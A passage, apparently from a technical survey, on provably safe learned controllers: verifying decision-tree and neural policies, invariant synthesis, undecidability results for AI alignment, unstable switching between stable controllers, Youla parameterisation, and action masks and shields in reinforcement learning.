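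Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The tree had achieved a perfect score over 50 test games, so testing had not revealed the problem. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs. One added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region. The other lengthened the paddle by one unit, which is an odd repair for a controller because it changes the game instead. Z3 proved that either repair removes every counterexample, and each check took under five seconds.

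The proof for balancing a pole on a cart is weaker. It took 1.5 seconds but covers only the first ten time steps, whereas the intended property had no time limit. It also replaces the physics with a linear approximation.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, removed the time limit by searching for the invariant itself. They look for a polynomial E that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones:

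$$E(s) > 0 \text{ for every unsafe } s, \qquad E(s) \le 0 \text{ for every starting } s, \qquad E(s') \le E(s) \text{ for every step } s \to s'$$

If E starts at or below zero, it never rises above zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the braking car, v²/(2b) − d nearly meets the conditions. It stays constant while the car brakes, but it rises while the car accelerates, which the third condition forbids even when the car has ample room to stop. This strictness excludes some valid invariants, but it makes the search for E a convex problem, which existing solvers can handle efficiently.

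A failure to find E does not mean that the program is unsafe. It may mean that the polynomial needs more terms, or that one simple program cannot cope with every starting state. Zhu and colleagues deal with the second possibility by a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Fit a simple program, usually a weighted sum of the state variables, to imitate the neural network while avoiding unsafe states.
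2. Search for an E that proves it safe from all the starting states.
3. If the search fails, halve the region of starting states around a sample point, and repeat from step 1.
4. If it succeeds, keep the program together with its E. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet, and begin again.

The result is a chain of if-statements, each of which runs one simple program in the region where its proof holds. For a standard oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its proof did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the loop produced a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two proofs together covered every starting state. The loop is not guaranteed to finish, because the regions can keep shrinking.

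Synthesis did finish on all 15 control problems tested, which had between 2 and 18 variables, and took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. In 1,000 simulated runs per problem, the original neural networks broke the safety condition on eight of the 15, including 60 times on a pendulum and 371 times on a filtered oscillator. With the proved program as a backup that could override them, the networks never broke it. The proved programs also worked on their own, but more slowly. The pole on a cart took 1,913 steps to settle, compared with 681 for the network with its backup.

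A person still has to choose the degree of the polynomial, so the proof search is also limited by hand. For the pendulum, the search found no invariant within two hours at degree 2 but found one in 23 seconds at degree 4. For a line of eight cars, it succeeded in about three minutes at degree 2 but ran out of time at degree 8.

Both methods check a program after the network has finished training, by which time a real machine could have crashed repeatedly. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, put the proof inside the training loop. Their system, Revel, keeps a neural network f, a simple program g, and an invariant φ that proves g safe. At each step the controller is

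$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

P# is a worst-case model that gives every state the environment might move to. The network f acts only when all those states lie inside φ, so the combined controller is safe in the model without anyone having to verify f.

After training improves the network f, Revel searches for a new g that imitates the improved controller, using a different linear rule in each of several regions. Before each adjustment to g, a verifier finds a box of parameter values that all give safe linear rules, and the search must stay inside that box. The new g comes with a new invariant, which usually lets the network do more in the next round.

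Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with two methods that have no such guarantee, on ten control problems. DDPG with a penalty for violations and constrained policy optimization, a method designed for safe learning, both broke the safety condition during training on eight of the ten. On a car-racing task, DDPG averaged 4,956 violations per training run. Revel matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven problems. On eight problems, however, it spent most of its time on proofs, an average of 87%. On the slowest problem, updating the program and its proof took about 7.7 hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network.

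Anderson and colleagues built each worst-case model, the first safe program and its invariant by hand. They warn that a user who describes the environment or the safety property wrongly may feel "an unwarranted sense of security".

### How far verification of neural networks has caught up

Neural networks are hard to verify because there can be so many cases to check. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Each ReLU splits the possible inputs in two, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, although many may never occur. A decision tree with 31 nodes has only 16 cases, one for each leaf. The racing network of Verma and colleagues had three layers of 600 neurons and some smaller layers, which made it too large for the verification tools of 2018.

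Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to verify a decision tree and a neural network. They tested how far the readings can move from a given state before the controller changes its action, which can be calculated without a model of the physics. For a 769-node tree that played Atari Pong, each calculation took just under 3 seconds. For a comparable network, Reluplex, then a leading network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished a fifth after an hour.

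By 2024 tools could do much more, but how much depended heavily on the question. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, give figures for several kinds of proof:

| What the proof covers | Largest networks |
|---|---|
| Small changes around one given input | Hundreds of thousands of ReLUs in some cases |
| A property of all inputs, with no physical system | 100 ReLUs |
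| Safety of the controlled system for unlimited time, earlier methods | About 30 neurons |
| The same, by Teuber and colleagues | 270 ReLUs |

Their method begins with a proof much like the one for the braking car. For a car following another, the proof establishes the permitted actions: braking fully at any time, holding a steady speed under one condition, and choosing any acceleration under another. The verifier then checks that the network's output is one of these actions in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it is, the proof also applies to the network, for a journey of any length.

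The same method proved that networks advising aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision are safe in some scenarios. It found counterexamples in others, and for unsafe scenarios in level flight it mapped the dangerous regions completely. A designer can use such a map to retrain the network or build a fallback controller.

This has closed part of the gap for small networks on problems that control engineers already understand. A person still has to supply the envelope. Once it exists, a run-time test can check the outputs of a network of any size, as in the braking program. Proving that the network itself stays within the envelope shows in advance that the test would never have to override the network.

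Learned controllers for larger robots are still hard to verify. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the growing complexity that made these controllers useful also makes it hard to be confident in them. Some of the alternatives they describe are weaker than proof. Falsification, for instance, searches for inputs that make a controller violate its specification, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

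Programs have also lost some of their advantage. VIPER's trees were easy to verify because both the trees and the game's physics were piecewise linear. The Python controllers that language models wrote for walking robots in 2026 need not be piecewise linear, and a robot's contact with the ground is far more complicated than a ball's bounce. A short program of this kind may be easier to inspect than a network but not much easier to prove safe.

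### Whether people can read these programs

There is less evidence that people can read learned programs than the frequency of the claim suggests. Verma and colleagues describe their programs as human-readable by construction, and add that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". Saulières's survey counts a policy as inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form", such as a set of rules, a tree, an equation or a program. It lists 54 works that produce such policies and another 34 that translate an opaque policy into one of these forms. Because the survey classifies works by the form of their output, a work can qualify without any test of whether people understand the result.

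Tree size is an obvious measure to use instead. VIPER's trees needed 3 nodes to balance the pole, 31 for simplified Pong, 769 for Atari Pong and 9,757 for a running robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a stricter standard, simulatability, which requires that a person can carry out the controller's calculation. Deep VIPER trees fail it, even though a computer can always list the rules behind a given action. Some of their size may come from the learning method, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not strike the best balance between size and performance.

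A program with few branches can still be hard to read. Zhu and colleagues call their programs interpretable, and their first one for the pendulum is. It outputs −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity, which pushes back against a lean. With a tighter safety limit, the program has three branches, and the first condition is that a polynomial with 13 terms is at most zero. The terms go up to the fourth power of the angle and of the angular velocity, and the coefficients range from −5,472 to 17,533. A person could evaluate the polynomial with a calculator, but it would be much harder to see which pendulum positions the condition covers or to notice a wrong coefficient. The proof needs the polynomial, so in this case verification has made the program harder to read.

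Pong is the best case here of inspection exposing a wrong strategy, although the Z3 solver first found a losing position. Bastani and colleagues examined that position by hand, found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and corrected it with one extra node. The original network did not lose from that position, so the tree had introduced the error, but they could not say whether the network had other errors. The tree's readable form was valuable mainly because it let them repair the fault without retraining.

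Reading alone works best for facts about the program itself, such as which sensors it ignores. It is much less reliable for predicting consequences, because the program does not describe the physics. The faulty braking test is a single line, shorter than the correct one, and looks sensible until someone works out how far the car travels after the next decision. Bastani and colleagues were similarly surprised by the task of balancing a pole without moving the cart. Their tree and the network it imitated both earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling upright, because the reward required only that the pole did not fall too far. They had to train another tree to imitate a different controller before they could prove stability, and the proof covered only small disturbances.

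## Classes in which every controller is safe

The safety proof for the braking program holds whatever the learner puts in the program's gap, so nobody has to check what was learned. Ideally, every task would have a hypothesis space in which every controller is safe, so that the search could return whichever one scores best. A famous theorem that seems to rule this out rules out something slightly different.

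### What Rice's theorem forbids

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. A property of behaviour, such as "never outputs 'left' in square 1", depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof shows that a checker for such a property would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose someone has a perfect checker for the "left" property. Take any program q, with its input fixed, and build a new program t:

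```
run q
then output "left" in square 1
```

If q finishes, t is unsafe. If q runs forever, t never outputs anything, so it never outputs "left". The checker's answer about t therefore settles whether q finishes. But Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a program could run that algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what was predicted.

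Rice's theorem applies to languages in which a programmer can write t. The cart's language has no way to run q, and a person can check all 21 of its programs. A designer can also check a program's form instead of its behaviour. A simple parser can tell whether a program contains the braking test in the right place, and the braking proof shows that programs of that form are safe. The theorem rules out only a checker that judges every program correctly, so a checker may also reject programs it cannot judge. Type checkers in ordinary programming languages do this, and they reject some harmless programs as a result.

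Restricting the controller may not be enough, because the environment can be complicated too. Shabadi and colleagues study a flat world divided into polygonal regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. An algorithm can decide whether a path exists from a given starting point to a target region. In three dimensions, the same problem is undecidable.

### Building only from verified operations

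Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose a design method based on this distinction between arbitrary and restricted programs. They assume a "judge", a computable function that takes a system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies the judge, so they start with a finite set of models and operations already proved to satisfy it and combine them only in ways that preserve the property. This gives an infinite set of systems that all satisfy the judge.

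They also require the system to halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. Standard neural networks meet this requirement because they have a finite number of layers, each of which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, a tester could in principle run all 2^L inputs through the network and the judge, so the question is decidable.

In practice, there are far too many inputs to check. The race car's 29 sensor readings, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 928 bits, which allows about 10²⁷⁹ different inputs at a single moment. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is intractable. They also acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, and that the same kind of construction can produce a provably misaligned system. They suggest instead running the judge alongside the system and replacing any output it rejects,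 which takes less computation. Someone must still write the judge, and they regard this as the main practical difficulty.

Loops can also undo the guarantee. A language model finishes each answer because its developers cap the number of steps, but an agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may never end. The judge was also defined for single outputs, not for the combined effect of a long series. The proposed remedy is a counter for the whole execution, or a final state that the system cannot leave. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit on the scale of 2⁸⁰ rather than 2^1,000,000, and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

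Melo and colleagues also propose a softer remedy, which is to penalise the system for running past the time when it should have stopped. A longer version of the paper from 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, writes the system's utility as

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The paper treats this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, which overstates the case. The cost makes stopping the better choice for a system that maximises U, but it cannot stop a system that has learned to do something else. A counter can.

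The most important part of the proposal, guaranteeing acceptable behaviour, is the least developed. Melo and colleagues show that a fixed sequence of halting parts also halts. They do not show that a fixed sequence of acceptable parts also behaves acceptably, apart from simple cases such as clipping an output to lie between 0 and 1.

### Whether a general system can stay certified

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem. He accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one finite system is safe. But he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats these structures as possible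 hardware configurations and argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering all of them.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a single algorithm that works for every statement, but it still allows a proof of a particular one. The braking proof, for example, covers infinitely many combinations of speed, distance and reaction time.

The paper's main result about self-modification is that, for a suitable rule Φ that turns each program into its next version, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem again, because "keeps the same safety status under Φ" is a non-trivial property of behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, the "Safety-Generality Dichotomy". It holds that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one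 will be, so lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

One of the paper's examples contradicts this conclusion. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ turns every program into one that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows, without any computation, that the next one will be unsafe. The theorem does apply to this example, but the undecidable part is whether the current version is safe, which is taken as known in the dichotomy.

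Some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable in the way the paper describes, but others are not. Suppose Φ instead makes a program run for ever on every input for which it used to output 0. If the current version always gives an answer, the next version will too only if the current one never outputs 0. No algorithm can decide whether a program ever outputs 0, even for programs that always finish.

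A system can also keep changing and remain certified. A learner could refill the gap in the braking program every night and produce different behaviour each time, and the same proof would cover every version. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the designer allows only a small, fixed set of changes, although the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself. The paper defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction, so much of the conflict between safety and generality comes from that definition.

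Another theorem in the paper covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage. If such a verifier accepts whenever it observes no faults, some sequence of systems will pass every check while misbehaving on other inputs. This limits what testing can establish, but the theorem does not apply to verifiers that analyse the code, such as the Z3 solver that examined the paddle's decision tree, because these can cover infinitely many inputs in finite time.

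### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

A class built from verified parts is safe only if the method of combining them preserves safety. Switching between controllers, which the racing grammar does with if-then-else, does not always preserve it.

In an invented example, a machine has two readings, x₁ and x₂, and both should be zero. The designer has approved two controllers, each of which adjusts each reading in proportion to the other one. With controller 1 the machine follows x′ = A₁x, and with controller 2 it follows x′ = A₂x, where x′ is the rate of change per second and

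$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -10 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 10 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both controllers are stable. Each one moves the state around the rest point (0, 0) in a shrinking ellipse. A full turn takes about two seconds and brings the state about 18% closer to rest. With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the ellipse is tall and narrow under controller 1 and low and wide under controller 2.

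A program could use controller 1 when the readings have different signs and controller 2 otherwise. If the state starts just below (1, 0), the readings differ in sign, so controller 1 takes the state along its tall ellipse to about (0, −3.0). The signs then match, so controller 2 takes the state along its wide ellipse to about (−9.1, 0). Each quarter turn lasts half a second and multiplies the distance from rest by about 3. After one full turn, the state is at about 82 times its starting distance from rest.

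The rate of change of the squared distance explains why:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2\right) = -0.2\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2\right) \mp 18\,x_1x_2$$

The minus sign applies to controller 1 and the plus sign to controller 2. Controller 1 can push the state outwards only when the signs differ, and controller 2 only when they agree. Used alone, each controller makes up for the outward push during the next quarter turn, but the program switches controllers before that can happen. Reversing one condition in the program swaps the two controllers and makes the unstable program stable, with the distance falling to about 30% of its value in each quarter turn.

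Lecture slides from TU Delft use the same example with every number multiplied by ten, which gives the same paths at ten times the speed. *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems*, which links this type of example to a 1998 paper by Branicky, is about systems whose law of motion is continuous at the switching boundary, as its title suggests. Instability therefore does not require a sudden jump in the law of motion there.

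The racing grammar allows a program like this. "Different signs" can be written as "(x₁ > 0 and −x₂ > 0) or (−x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0)", and each controller needs only the proportional part of a PID rule, with a target of zero. A designer could therefore certify every PID controller in a library and still have a language that contains unstable programs.

Testing fixed blends of the two controllers would not expose the fault either, because every weighted average of A₁ and A₂ is stable. Yet switching between A₁ and A₂ every half second makes the state diverge from almost any starting point. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found two-dimensional systems with this behaviour. The paper itself shows that even stability under every repeating pattern of switches does not guarantee stability under arbitrary switching.

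Safe actions can also add up to an unsafe total. Suppose a pump may give a patient up to 5 mg of a drug each hour. The body clears 20% of the drug per hour, and more than 20 mg in the body is dangerous. A single 5 mg dose is harmless, so a rule that limits each dose to 5 mg looks safe. But if a controller gives the full dose every hour, the amount in the body after n doses is

$$25\,(1 - 0.8^n) \text{ mg}$$

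After seven doses this is 19.8 mg, and after eight it is 20.8 mg. No single dose broke the rule.

### Repairing the combination

One way to make switching between controllers safe is to check them all against the same Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. A controller is stable if it always makes this number fall. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Lin and Antsaklis, 2009) explains that if every controller in a set makes the same function fall, any pattern of switching between them is stable. The shared function plays the same role here as the invariant did for braking. It lets the designer check each controller separately and then allow any if-then-else program that uses them.

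For the two controllers above, a formula in *Dwell time for local stability of switched systems* (2017) gives the Lyapunov functions V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² for controller 1 and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² for controller 2. No single function works for both, because it would guarantee stability under all switching, and one program that switches between them makes the state diverge. The designer has to remove at least one of the controllers, even though each is stable by itself.

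Some sets of controllers are much easier to check. For linear systems, a shared function always exists if all the matrices are stable and commute, meaning that multiplying any two gives the same result in either order. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of systems that are stable under arbitrary switching but have no shared quadratic function, so a search limited to quadratic functions can fail even when switching is safe. A more complicated shared function always exists in such cases, but it may be hard to find.

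The designer can also keep both controllers and limit how often the program switches. This minimum interval is called the dwell time. Under its own controller, each of the two functions falls in proportion to e^(−0.2τ) over τ seconds. When the program switches, the other function can be up to ten times as large as the one that was falling. The fall outweighs this jump if

$$10\,e^{-0.2\tau} < 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau > \frac{\ln 10}{0.2} \approx 11.5 \text{ seconds}$$

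Any program that keeps each controller running for longer than this is stable, whatever its conditions. However, it may have to keep using an unsuitable controller for almost six full turns. Lin and Antsaklis also describe an average dwell time, which permits occasional fast switches as long as they are not too frequent overall.

Certifying that each part is stable is not strictly necessary, either. Lin and Antsaklis point out that careful switching between unstable systems can produce a stable one, so a designer who admits only stable parts also excludes some good programs.

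The pump needs a budget held in its state. Its software keeps a running estimate m of the drug in the body and allows a dose only if

$$0.8\,m + \text{dose} \le 20$$

The estimate then never exceeds 20 mg, whichever controller chooses the doses. The software that enforces the limit must store m where the learned program cannot change it. A restart that resets m to zero would allow another 20 mg, much as an outer loop can restart a language model that has a step limit. The execution counter that Melo and colleagues propose is a similar budget for steps, and it works only if it covers the outermost loop.

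The budget also depends on the assumed clearance rate. A controller that keeps m at 20 gives 4 mg an hour, so in a patient who clears only 10% an hour, the true amount would climb towards 40 mg. A lifetime limit of 20 mg would need no assumption about clearance, but the pump could give only four full doses before stopping permanently.

### All the stabilising controllers and no others

For linear systems, the Youla parameterisation describes a class that contains every stabilising controller and no others. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) credits it to a 1976 paper by Youla and colleagues.

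A one-dimensional example shows the idea. A machine's position x doubles at every step unless something corrects it, and it also receives a command u and an unknown push w:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The command u = −2x cancels the doubling and serves as a base controller. Suppose a learner tries to improve on it by adding a term r·x. The position then follows x_{t+1} = r·x_t + w_t and is stable only if r lies between −1 and 1. Training can easily move r outside this range.

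Youla's method gives the learner different information. The controller predicts each new position from the previous position and command, and passes on only the error in the prediction, which here equals the last push. If the learner adds q times this error, the result is

$$x_{t+1} = w_t + q\,w_{t-1}$$

Bounded pushes now produce bounded positions for every value of q. The learner can change q at every step, in any pattern, as long as q stays within a fixed bound. Switching between stable controllers caused the failure in the earlier example, but it does no harm here.

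In larger linear systems, some of the state is hidden, so a component called an observer estimates it and predicts the next reading. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the prediction errors "surprises". A learned system Q takes the surprises as input, and its output is added to the base controller's command. The observer receives the combined command and accounts for its effect, so the surprises do not depend on Q's output. Q therefore cannot create a feedback loop through the machine, and the whole system is stable for any stable Q.

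Conversely, any stabilising controller can be rewritten as the base controller plus some stable Q. Barbara and colleagues state both directions for nonlinear controllers of linear systems, using a demanding form of stability in which runs that start in different states must converge and small changes in the inputs must have proportionately small effects. The restriction removes only destabilising controllers, so it does not reduce performance for a designer who requires this form of stability, whereas the racing grammar made the car slower.

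Q can be a neural network. Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which has a formula that turns any list of real numbers into a stable network. Ordinary gradient training can therefore adjust the numbers without constraints, and every controller produced during training is stable.

In one test, the reward encouraged small commands but did not account for stability. Doing nothing earned the highest reward but made the system unstable. The learned controller earned substantially more reward than the base controller and kept the system stable. As in the cart's staircase problem, the reward favoured a harmful policy, but here the class did not contain that policy.

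A second test used a problem whose best controller is very close to instability. Barbara and colleagues compared their method with networks that received the raw readings instead of the surprises. Some of these networks seemed stable over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla controllers stayed stable throughout.

This guarantee depends on an accurate model. Suppose the position in the small example grows by a factor of 2.1 per step, while the controller still assumes 2. The prediction errors now depend on past positions, which restores the feedback loop. With an exact model any q was stable, but with this 5% error the system is stable only if q lies between −10 and 9. Barbara and colleagues handle such errors by limiting how strongly Q can react. They tested this on a pole-balancing task where the pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, a range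 the designer had to state in advance. Their controllers were stable over the whole range, while a conventional recurrent network added to the same base controller became unstable with light poles.

The result is weaker still for nonlinear machines. When the state is known only imperfectly, the surprises can depend on the commands even if the model is exact. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which two runs with the same constant disturbance settle into different patterns. The motion still stays within bounds that depend on the size of the disturbance, but the stronger guarantee of convergence no longer holds.

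Earlier nonlinear versions also need a machine that is already stable, or a controller or observer that works from every starting state. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) avoids these requirements by starting from a linear controller and adding a learned nonlinear part. However, its guarantee covers only states near the operating point.

Even the complete linear result concerns only stability, which is weaker than most people's idea of safety. With q = 1,000, a push that moves the machine 1 mm leads to a swing of a metre, and the controller still counts as stable. Controller 1 from the switching example is also stable by itself, but from (1, 0) it takes the state three times as far from rest within half a second, so the machine would hit a wall at distance 2.

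## Limiting the actions: masks and shields

Keeping a machine away from a wall means ruling out particular actions in particular places. A designer can do this by restricting the controller's output without constraining its internal form.

The simplest such limit is a fixed action vocabulary. If the delivery cart has no "left" command, training cannot make it drive into the staircase. But the cart also cannot back up from square 4, where backing up is harmless and may be useful if something blocks the way.

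A mask avoids this problem because it depends on the state. As *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) explains, a designer can write it by hand or have a model learn it, and it can exclude irrelevant or unavailable actions as well as unsafe ones. Inside a neural network, the mask acts on the scores that the network gives to the actions. The softmax formula turns these scores z into probabilities:

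$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the cart's network scores left, right and wait at 2, 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. To mask "left", the software replaces its score with a very large negative number. Its probability drops to practically zero, and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) adds that the masked action is excluded from the training update.

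Masks can help learning as well as safety. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) examines learners that have no mask and must discover invalid actions by trying them. Each failure lowers the action's score. Because the network uses the same internal features in many states, the score also falls in states the learner has not visited, where the action may be valid.

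The rules of a game already define a mask. A safety mask is harder to write, because a harmless action can still lead to a state where harm can no longer be avoided. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) notes that computing the mask can be the main bottleneck, and that practitioners who cannot compute it in advance usually go back to penalties.

### Computing a shield

A shield spares the designer from judging each action by eye. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, describe how engineers compute one. In its strictest form the method works like this:

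1. Write the safety specification as a set of unsafe states. A time limit also fits this form if the state includes a clock.
2. Build the environment model, which lists every state that might follow each action in each state. It needs no probabilities, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination.
3. Mark all unsafe states as dangerous. Then mark every state in which each available action might lead to a dangerous state. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.
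4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 3 would have marked it. A system that starts in an unmarked state therefore stays in unmarked states, whatever action the controller proposes and whatever the environment does within the model. The marking takes time proportional to the size of the model. Engineers normally have to know the model beforehand, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes shields for models learned from data.

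This example simplifies the drone grid in the review. A drone must fly one square north or east at every step, so it cannot hover or turn back. A gust may carry it one square northeast instead. A building fills column 5 in rows A to C. The sky north of row C is open, and the trip ends safely there.

```
      1      2      3      4      5
C    N, E   N, E   N, E   N      building
B    N, E   N, E   N      (1)    building
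A    N, E   N      (2)    (1)    building
```

Each letter is an action the finished shield allows, and each number is the round in which step 3 marked that square as dangerous.

The first round marks 4A and 4B. From 4B, flying east hits the building, and flying north hits it if there is a gust. Square 4C stays unmarked because a gust there carries the drone past the corner into open sky. The second round marks 3A because flying north from it might end in 4B, and flying east ends in 4A or 4B. The third round adds no squares, so the marking stops.

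Flying east from 2A is unsafe, even though the next square is empty and the drone cannot hit the building within two moves. Once the drone is in 3A, no choice of moves rules out a crash. If it flies north, for example, a gust can take it to 4B, where a second gust can blow it into the building. A mask that checked only one or two moves ahead would allow the drone to fly east from 2A. The shield blocks east in 2A, 3B and 4C, and leaves the controller both options in the other six safe squares.

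### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the learner the list of allowed actions, usually as a mask, and the learner picks from it. A post-shield lets the learner pick any action and replaces an unsafe choice before the machine carries it out. Both can enforce the same set of safe actions, but they affect learning differently.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, as versions of PPO, deep Q-learning and other common methods do. Post-shields work with any algorithm, but the designer has to choose what replaces a blocked action. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the learner rates highest.

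Post-shields can also distort learning. Suppose the drone's network keeps choosing east in 2A and the shield keeps flying north instead. If training credits the resulting reward to "east", the network learns that east is a good move, and the drone will fly east as soon as someone removes the shield. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the machine actually carried out. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, go further and assign the rejected action a value of zero, in a setting where rewards are never negative. They warn that without some such correction, a learner can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with a high estimated reward.

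Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with two kinds of replacement on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Plain replacement substituted any safe action, while projection substituted the safe action closest to the learner's choice. All three methods kept the machines safe. Plain replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, although it is comparatively simple to build, and a small penalty for each intervention improved the results further. Two control tasks are limited evidence, but they suggest that masking is not always the better choice.

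### Allowing a small risk

The strict shield treats a rare gust like a certain one. In some environments it would block nearly everything, so engineers often use probabilities and a risk threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where P is the probability of moving to s′, and p_min is the probability of an eventual violation from s′ if the controller acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

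Suppose a gust comes 10% of the time. In 4B the best move is north, which fails with probability 0.1. In 3A, flying north fails only if two gusts come in a row, so the risk is 0.01. Flying east from 2A leads to 3A nine times out of ten and otherwise to 3B, which is safe, so its risk is 0.009. With a threshold of 0.02, the shield now allows this move. If the drone reaches 4B, no action meets the threshold, so Pranger and Könighofer's software offers the least risky one, which is to fly north.

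A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, in which action A is safe and action B fails 10% of the time. The specification allows a total risk of 10%. At every step the shield permits B, because a controller that takes B now and A ever after stays within the limit. But a controller that takes B all four times fails with probability

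$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested shields on a power-management task with a 1% limit on the risk of failure. Under a common type of threshold shield, an agent trained only for reward had a 47.9% risk of failure, and the shield never blocked an action. A strict shield kept the risk at zero, but in another task, a slippery corridor with a pit, it allowed only 2% of a similar agent's choices.

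They also proved that no shield can solve this problem completely. For example, a machine may enter room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and each room offers one safe action and one that always fails. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A controller that chooses the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit, but one that chooses it in both is not. When the controller picks the dangerous action in room 1, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with an acceptable controller. If it allows the action in both rooms, it fails to stop an unacceptable one.

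Designers therefore have to give up some freedom of action or some safety. Heck and colleagues build shields that keep the total risk within the limit by adding permitted choices one at a time and checking the total each time. In the power-management task, such a shield held the risk to 1% and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices. Goodall and Belardinelli instead divide the overall limit among the steps, and their guarantee holds for any learner. An even division is usually too cautious. In the four-step example, it gives 2.5% per step, so the shield would never allow B, even though taking it once is acceptable. Goodall and Belardinelli get better results with a running budget, from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

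### What shields do to violations, reward and learning speed

Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages on a grid where a second drone was modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded learner never collided and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, but collided many times on the way. The shield handled the hardest part of the task, avoiding the other drone, so the learner only had to find the target.

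In a second test, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The learners with a 3% or 5% limit learned faster and earned more than the unshielded one. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward.

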